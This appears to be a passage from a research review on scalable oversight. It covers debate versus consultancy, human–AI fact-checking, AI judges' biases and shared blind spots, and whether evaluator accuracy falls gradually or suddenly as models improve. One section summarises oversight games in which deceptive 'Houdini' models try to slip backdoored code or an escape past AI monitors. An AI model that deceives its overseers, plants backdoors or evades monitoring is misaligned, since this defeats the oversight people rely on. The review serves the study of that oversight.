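Newer studies with people also favour debate, mostly under similar conditions. In Carro and colleagues' study, non-experts gained nothing from a single adviser assigned to the true or the false claim, but they corrected their judgements after hearing both sides, while weaker AI models did not. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human evaluators were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, and both human and AI judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the earlier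 experiments in September 2026 and still described debate's advantage as a finding about advisers who must defend the wrong answer half the time.

### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

An AI can also help by finding evidence and leaving the decision to the evaluator. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. Their AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It ran 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed on the verdict.

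The AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for people working alone. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote of several people. Using people's votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. A similar division of labour had barely improved accuracy in the study by Xu and colleagues, where the model's confidence was less informative.

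Jain and colleagues then gave different groups different parts of the AI's output. On the 280 difficult sentences, what people saw affected them as follows:

- **Search results and quotations.** Individual accuracy rose from 69.3% to 73.3%. People did better than unaided people where the AI's verdict was right, and no worse where it was wrong.
- **The same evidence with the AI's reasoning and verdict.** People were right about 86% of the time where the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people where it was wrong. Overall, they gained nothing significant.
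- **Two write-ups arguing for opposite verdicts.** This one-round debate made no significant difference, whether the AI was right or wrong. People may have ignored it.

An AI's verdict can mislead people even when it comes with the evidence they need to check it, but quotations shown without the verdict can still help when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when several people who had seen only the evidence voted on the difficult sentences.

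After people from the same pool had gained more practice, unaided individuals were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, and evidence no longer helped them on the difficult sentences. Seeing the full output, with the verdict and a confidence score, now made them less accurate than working alone.

Dividing the work by confidence also limits which errors people can correct. The AI got about 236 sentences wrong, but the 280 sentences that people checked included only about 111 of those errors. People did not check the other 125, so even perfect evaluators could not have raised overall accuracy above about 93.5%.

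Jain and colleagues' experiment is one of the few with human evaluators to include something like open consultancy. Some groups saw the AI's verdict and reasons, but the AI was right on only 60.5% of the sentences in that comparison. Recchia and colleagues used a model that was right 75% of the time, and the research guidelines they added did not help. Michael, Khan and Carro and their colleagues each told single advisers which side to argue, Kenton and colleagues had no human evaluators, and McAleese and colleagues did not compare critiques with consultancy. None of these experiments shows that critiques or debate make people more accurate than open consultancy with a mostly correct model.

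### AI judges in place of people

If people add little to an AI's verdict, developers may prefer to use the AI alone. Stronger models are often better judges. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) had five models choose between pairs of answers to QuALITY questions. Larger models were generally more accurate and less likely to change their choice when the order of the answers was reversed.

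The pattern is less clear on longer work. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested 14 AI judges on the work of research agents, which are AI systems that search for information and write reports. The researchers planted one flaw in a copy of each piece of work, and a judge succeeded if it scored the original higher than the copy. The best success rates were 46% for flaws in reasoning, 55% for flaws in tool use and 48% for flaws in reports. A tie counted as a failure, so these figures can't be compared with guessing. Newer or larger models did not always do better. For example, GPT-5-mini found 43.5% of the flaws in reports, while GPT-5.4 found 38.0%.

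An AI judge can also agree with experts on rankings while giving biased scores. In Arnal, Denfir and colleagues' *EuroExec* (2026), 47 business experts graded six models' answers to 413 management problems. An AI judge, DeepSeek v4-Pro, agreed with individual experts on how to rank the answers more than the experts agreed with one another. But on a five-point scale, it gave the best model 4.54 and the worst 2.72, while the experts gave them 4.14 and 3.04. If the experts are right, this judge scores strong models too high, and those are the models whose errors evaluators most need help with.

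A stronger judge may also become too strict when it receives more information. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) studied AI agents handling simulated requests from airline and shop customers. Two people labelled 120 conversations. In 11 of them, the agent had made a change that company policy did not allow, such as cancelling a booking the customer had no right to cancel. In 55, it had done everything correctly. AI judges then read the full conversations, with or without the policy document.

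| AI judge | Policy document | Forbidden changes caught (of 11) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | No | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 5 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 11 | 40 |

The document made almost no difference to the weaker judges. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden change but failed nearly three-quarters of the correct conversations. In 53 conversations, including those with forbidden changes, the wrong decision was made about whether or how to change the customer's data. Sol caught 34 of these without the document and 51 with it. Combined with the correct conversations it failed, these figures give a d′ of about 1.2 with or without the document, so the document made Sol stricter but no better at telling right from wrong.

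These numbers are small, and Im was one of the two people who labelled the conversations. Even people found the policy hard to apply. The two labellers disagreed about compliance in about a quarter of the conversations, even after they had agreed on how to interpret the policy.

A simple rule with no AI failed any conversation in which the agent changed data when the task called for no change, or changed nothing when the task called for one. It caught all 11 forbidden changes and wrongly failed only two of the 55 correct conversations. It missed 29 of the 53 wrong decisions, mostly because it doesn't check whether a permitted change has the right content. Someone must also specify in advance which tasks call for a change.

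### When judges share blind spots

A second opinion adds little if it tends to be wrong in the same cases as the first. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 answers are wrong. An AI judge misses 30 of them and rejects 10% of the right answers, so 3.6% of the answers it accepts are wrong. A developer adds a second judge with the same error rates and keeps only the answers that both accept.

| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
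|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 30 | 810 | 3.6% |
| Two judges with independent errors | 9 | 729 | 1.2% |
| Two judges that miss 25 of the same wrong answers | 25 | 729 | 3.3% |

In the last row, the second judge removes five wrong answers and 81 right ones. Agreement between the two judges is hardly better evidence than one judge's verdict. Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Great Models Think Alike* that similarity between models undermines AI oversight in this way.

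The problem is most obvious when a model judges its own work. In Mahbub and Feng's study, the larger models were more accurate judges overall, but their accuracy fell the most when their own answer was the wrong one. DeepSeek-V3 was more accurate than Llama 4 Scout overall but less accurate in these cases. It rated its own answer above the other model's in 73% of comparisons, but its answer was actually better in 66%.

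Part of this bias came from style. When Mahbub and Feng replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms, the judge recognised its work less often and chose its own wrong answers less often. They expected to reduce the bias further by having the judge rewrite the competing answer in its own words, but the bias grew. Without the differences in style, the judge apparently chose the answer it agreed with. Hiding who wrote an answer therefore can't correct an error that the judge and the author share.

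Using a different company's model helps only if that model doesn't make the same mistake. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, for example, models from three other developers often all accepted the same wrong mathematics answer. A check is more useful if it fails for different reasons than the model does. Program tests, proof checkers and Im's simple rule can provide such a check, and so can people, as they did for the sentences where Jain and colleagues' AI was least confident. If every judge accepts a wrong answer, comparing their verdicts won't reveal the error, and developers will need a gold label from another source.

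## Gradual decline or sudden drop

Developers can test evaluators only on models that already exist, so it matters whether any decline in accuracy is gradual or sudden. If evaluators lose a few points of accuracy with each new model, developers can anticipate further losses. But if accuracy holds steady and then collapses, developers can't infer much from good results today about how accurately evaluators will judge the model after next.

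No published study appears to have tracked how well people recognise errors across many levels of model sophistication. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues had answers from 32 models, but reported people's mistakes by task difficulty, not by model. The available evidence comes from related tasks: telling machine-written text from human text, rating translations, and games between AI systems. Average accuracy on the first task fell gradually, but one skilled evaluator's performance dropped to almost complete failure from one model to the next.

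### Three possible shapes

The skill gap is the model's skill at a task minus the evaluator's. As it widens, accuracy could fall in three ways:

- **Steady fall.** Every increase in the gap costs the same number of points until evaluators are guessing.
- **S-curve.** Accuracy barely changes while the evaluator is far ahead, falls quickly in the middle, and levels off once the model is far ahead.
- **Step.** Accuracy stays the same up to a certain gap and then drops all at once.

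Suppose evaluators choose between two answers, and their accuracy falls from 80% to 50% across eight models, each more capable than the last by the same amount.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady fall | 80% | 76% | 71% | 67% | 63% | 59% | 54% | 50% |
| S-curve | 80% | 79% | 76% | 70% | 60% | 54% | 51% | 50% |
| Step | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

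A developer who tested only the first three models would have seen evaluators' accuracy fall by nine points, four points or not at all, depending on the case, although evaluators end up guessing in every case.

### Telling machine-written text from human text

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper introducing GPT-3, has the best data on several levels of sophistication. Eight versions of the model, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each wrote short articles for 25 news headlines. About 80 Americans per version read either the real article or the generated one for each headline and judged whether a person or a machine had written it.

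People were right 76% of the time with the smallest model. As model size increased, their accuracy was 61%, 68%, 62%, 62%, 60%, 55% and, with the largest, 52%. Guessing would give 50%. They spent more time on the larger models' articles, so the decline was not simply due to less effort.

These results fit a steady fall fairly well if each tenfold increase in parameters counts as the same increase in sophistication. The best-fitting straight line drops about 6.5 points per tenfold increase and reaches 50% at about the size of the largest version. On a plain count of parameters, most of the fall comes early. Accuracy had already dropped 16 of the 24 points by the 6.7-billion version, which is less than 4% of the size of the largest. Whether a decline counts as steady therefore depends on how researchers measure sophistication, although a true step would appear as a step on either scale.

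*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) compared only two generations of models, too few to distinguish between the three shapes. Its 780 participants correctly judged whether a human or a machine had written a text 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% when it was GPT-3. In both cases, about half of the answers were "definitely" human or machine, so confidence did not fall along with accuracy.

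Participants' explanations suggest that they failed because they were looking for mistakes in spelling and grammar, which GPT-3 rarely made. In a sample of comments from people who had read GPT-3's texts, nearly half of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and style, and only a quarter concerned content. Brief training with examples raised accuracy to only 55%.

#### One expert's sudden failure

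Some people are far better than others at spotting AI-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had nine freelancers judge whether magazine and newspaper articles were written by AI. The four who rarely or never used AI for writing did little better than guessing, spotting 57% of the AI articles but also flagging about half of the human ones. The five who often used it spotted 93% of the AI articles and flagged about 4% of the human ones.

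Those five then judged articles from other models, including o1-pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released during the study. Their majority verdict was wrong for only one of 300 articles. But one of the five, who had spotted between 87% and 100% of AI articles in the first three rounds, spotted only 17% of o1-pro's. When the researchers told o1-pro to write more like a human, the same person spotted none. Russell and colleagues think this expert relied too much on informal writing as a sign of a human author.

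The drop looks sudden, but this is hard to see in the group average. Average detection among the five evaluators fell from 93% with GPT-4o to 79% with o1-pro, and nearly all of that fall came from one evaluator. The average of the other four barely changed (94% and 95%). Many sudden individual drops can also look like a gradual decline when averaged. If ten evaluators each fell from 90% to 50% accuracy, each at a different one of ten successive models, their average would fall by a steady four points per model.

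#### Why authorship is a different question

People who can't tell whether a person or a machine wrote a text may still recognize whether it is correct. If a machine imitated human writing perfectly, readers could only guess who wrote it, but a wrong answer would still contain an error, however well it was written. Readers can also know that a machine wrote something and still miss its mistakes.

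*AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) compared AI and professional translations of the openings of 15 recent novels. Readers could not reliably tell which was which, but in close reading they significantly preferred the human versions. Beliefs about authorship may have influenced these preferences, since readers often preferred whichever version they thought was human.

### Rating machine translations

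Translation offers a closer parallel to evaluating AI answers, because raters judge quality rather than authorship. It also has a long record of human ratings from the annual competition at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Researchers had found that crowd workers, non-specialists paid to do small online tasks, could rate the systems of 2012 adequately if careless answers were filtered out.

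In 2018, Hassan and colleagues reported that a new system had matched professional translators on Chinese news, based partly on ratings from bilingual crowd workers. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) tested the same system by asking professional translators whether its output or a human translation conveyed the meaning better. For single sentences, they chose the machine's version 50% of the time and the human's 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. For whole articles, they chose the machine's 37% of the time and the human's 52%.

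Even professionals therefore missed the difference until they saw enough text. One article was about an app that the human translator always called "WeChat Move the Car". The machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different places. A reader might accept any of these names in a single sentence, but could see the inconsistency when reading the whole article.

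*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) reports a later experiment that did compare experts with non-experts. Two professional translators and three language-technology researchers ranked a human translation and translations by the strong system and an older system. Both groups ranked them in that order and clearly separated the strong system from the older one. Only the professionals' ratings showed a significant difference between the human translation and the strong system's.

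Non-experts still ranked the human translation first, but by a smaller margin. This is a weaker result than finding that they could no longer tell human from machine translation. A significance test turns a gradual loss of precision into a yes-or-no result, which can make a gradual decline look like a sudden drop.

#### Crowd workers and professionals on the same scale

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, re-examined translations from the 2020 WMT competition, with ten versions of each text, including human ones. Professional translators marked every error and its severity. WMT's official ratings correlated weakly with the professionals' results for English to German, and negatively for Chinese to English. The official raters for Chinese to English were crowd workers who compared each translation with a reference translation, not with the Chinese original,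 so they differed from the professionals in more than expertise.

Freitag and colleagues also had crowd workers and professionals rate the translations on the same scale from 0 to 6. The rank correlations below follow from the published averages, with 1 meaning the same order:

| | Crowd workers' averages | Professionals' averages | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 4.85–5.31 | 3.32–5.16 | 0.94 |
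| Chinese to English | 4.83–5.11 | 3.89–4.34 | 0.34 |

Crowd workers gave higher scores than the professionals and saw smaller differences between translations in both languages, but they still ranked the German translations almost as the professionals did. They failed to do so for the Chinese texts, where the professionals' average scores for the machine systems were only 0.14 points apart, compared with 0.63 for German. Part of this failure is explained by the systems having become nearly equal, which would make them harder to rank even for raters whose accuracy had not declined. But crowd workers also ranked one human translation of the Chinese texts seventh out of ten, while the professionals ranked it second, well ahead of every machine.

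Agreement among evaluators can't show whether their accuracy has collapsed, because they can agree with one another and still be wrong. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) describes a 2021 comparison in which the average ratings of crowd workers and experts were almost uncorrelated. Yet the crowd workers agreed with one another slightly more than the experts did in their first round (0.49 against 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement).

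#### Ratings of recent systems

Raters seem to catch much of what they would otherwise miss when they have more time. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) had two groups re-rate eight English-to-Russian translations from the 2024 WMT competition, seven by machines and one by a person. The first group had strong English but were not required to have translation training, and used nearly the same method as WMT's raters. The second group were professional translators, who used a more detailed method.

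| Raters | Typical time per passage | Errors marked per passage | Groups of translations they could tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 2 |
| Skilled non-translators | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 6 |
| Professional translators | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 7 |

The skilled non-translators came close to the professionals, so a lack of professional training can't explain most of WMT's poor results. Popov and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to how carefully they selected raters, but those raters also took more than four times as long as WMT's, and the study can't separate the effects of selection and time. It also has no independent list of true errors, so some of the extra errors its raters marked may not be real.

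Professionals also have trouble judging translations. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, measured how closely people who checked the same translation agreed on its errors. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was 0.45 for major errors, 0.33 for minor errors, and only 0.10 on which passages had no errors. Results from professional annotators on a second set of texts were similar. As translation systems improve, choosing the best one depends increasingly on minor errors, which people agree on less than major ones.

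One response is to show evaluators several outputs at once. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) had professional translators rate ten English-to-Japanese translations of each text, either one at a time or several side by side. When raters saw three at once, the typical difference between two raters' scores for the same translation fell from 20 to 17 points out of 100, and the time per passage fell from 78 to 54 seconds.

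The change also moved the human translation from fifth place to third. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first either way. In Freitag and colleagues' earlier study, professionals had ranked every human translation above every machine translation. Machines may have overtaken human translators since then, at least for these texts, or professionals may be overlooking the machines' remaining errors. The ratings alone can't show which explanation is right, because no better group of evaluators has checked them.

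### Games between AI overseers and stronger AIs

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight changes with the skill of the overseer and of the model being overseen, using AI models as the overseers. The models played games with two roles, a "Guard" that tries to oversee and a "Houdini" that tries to get past it. Many models played both roles against one another, and the researchers used the formula behind Arena's rankings to turn the results into a rating for each model in each role. Under this formula, a Guard's chance of winning depends only on the difference between its rating and the Houdini's.

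Engels and colleagues then related each model's rating in a game to its general ability, for which they used its Arena rating. They expected three phases:

1. Below some level of ability, a model is too weak to play, and small improvements make no difference.
2. Above that level, its game rating rises in a straight line.
3. Beyond a second level, it already plays as well as the game allows, and its rating stops rising.

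A simple counting game followed this flat, sloping, flat pattern, apart from some deviations among weaker models. In the four oversight games, the lines differed by role:

| Game | Houdini's rating as general ability rises | Guard's rating as general ability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia: villagers try to identify a secret killer | Rises | Rises faster |
| Debate: a judge decides which debater is right | Flat | Rises |
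| Backdoor code: a reviewer looks for hidden behaviour in a program | Rises steeply | Rises slightly |
| Wargames: a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping | Mostly flat | Rises |

For a human overseer, the Houdini column matters most, because people's skill stays roughly constant while models improve. A person's success rate should stay the same where the line is flat and follow an S-curve where it slopes. For example, if a person starts 400 points ahead in a game and each successive model gains 200 points, the person's chance of winning falls from 91% to 76%, 50%, 24% and then 9%. If the first models are too weak to play, the person's success rate stays constant for a period before it declines.

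This is only suggestive evidence about human evaluators. The S-curve comes from a rating formula that Engels and colleagues assumed. They also instructed the Houdini models to deceive, whereas most errors in AI answers are not deliberate. A human evaluator's skill may also vary much more between subjects than a single rating implies, so that someone might catch every arithmetic mistake but no legal ones.

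The results for backdoor code also show that a slope can be misleading. More capable Houdinis won more often because they were better at producing backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to get past a Guard than those of less capable Houdinis. If the same held for people, the share of working backdoors they caught would stay level even as the rating gap widened.

### How a gradual change can look or become abrupt

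A smooth decline in one measure can be a steep one in another. Suppose an evaluator checks an argument of 20 steps and judges each step independently:

| Accuracy on each step | 99% | 97% | 95% | 93% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of judging all 20 correctly | 82% | 54% | 36% | 23% | 12% |

An evaluator who rejects any argument with a step that looks wrong accepts 82% of sound 20-step arguments at 99% accuracy per step, but only 12% at 90%. Accuracy per step falls by nine points and the acceptance rate falls by 70, so a gradual decline in skill can produce a steep drop in results. The evaluator still rejects about 99% of arguments with one flawed step, because mistaken objections to other steps make up for missed flaws. A study that reported only this rejection rate would not show that the evaluator had begun rejecting most sound arguments.

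Voting creates a real threshold. Developers often ask several evaluators about the same output and take the majority verdict. With two possible verdicts and independent evaluators, the results are as follows:

| Accuracy of each evaluator | Majority of 5 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 98% |
| 55% | 59% | 84% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 45% | 41% | 16% |
| 40% | 32% | 2% |

Adding evaluators to a panel makes its majority verdict more reliable when individual accuracy is above 50% and less reliable when it is below. As the panel grows, the curve of panel accuracy against individual accuracy approaches a step at 50%. Individual accuracy can fall below 50% in practice, since Wen and colleagues' evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time in one set-up. A developer who knew that evaluators were below 50% could reverse their verdicts, but would need gold labels to find out.

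Real evaluators are not independent, and if all five make the same mistakes, the majority is no more accurate than one person. Questions also differ, and the 50% threshold applies to each one separately. Suppose evaluators are right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% on the other half. Their average is 60%, but a majority of five is right only about 58% of the time, because voting lowers accuracy on the hard half more than it raises accuracy on the easy half. The range can be even wider in practice, as only 12% of verdicts on GPT-3's most convincing news article were correct. As models improve, questions may fall below 50% accuracy one by one, so the average falls gradually even though the majority verdict on each question changes abruptly.

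A majority vote can also delay signs that evaluators are becoming less accurate. Among Russell and colleagues' five experts, one failed almost completely on o1-pro's articles, but the vote hid this and would have hidden a second such failure. If three of the five had relied on the same sign of human writing, the majority would have begun to miss most of the AI articles.

### How many models a study needs

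There is no accepted minimum number of capability levels a study should test, but the number of adjustable values in each shape gives a rough guide. A straight line has two, its height and its slope. A step has three: the accuracy before the drop, the accuracy after it, and where it occurs. An S-curve has four if its upper and lower levels are unknown, and so does Engels and colleagues' flat, sloping, flat line. A shape with four adjustable values can usually fit any four results, so a study needs at least five capability levels before its results can be evidence against that shape.

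Five models are enough to distinguish a steep decline from a sudden drop only if at least two of them lie in the stretch where accuracy is falling. If that stretch covers a quarter of the range, researchers need about eight evenly spaced models, or a first round of tests to find the stretch and a second to test more models within it.

Researchers also need many verdicts on each model. In the example with eight models, the best-fitting straight line differs from the step by up to 12 points but from the S-curve by less than four. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a straight line at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need roughly 50 independent verdicts per model if accuracy actually fell in a step, and roughly 400 if it followed the S-curve. The GPT-3 experiment had eight levels, but its margins of error were three to four points, too wide to tell a gentle S-curve from a straight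 line.

Engels and colleagues chose between simpler and more complex curves using the Akaike information criterion, a score that improves with a closer fit and worsens with each added parameter. Researchers could do the same with human verdicts if the tasks, time limits and evaluators' expertise stay the same from model to model. They should fit the share of errors caught and the share of right answers rejected separately, because evaluators who defer to the model when unsure can keep their overall accuracy high while catching fewer errors. They should also publish each evaluator's results, since averages can hide sudden drops in individual accuracy. A study still can't rule out a sudden drop with models stronger than those it tested.
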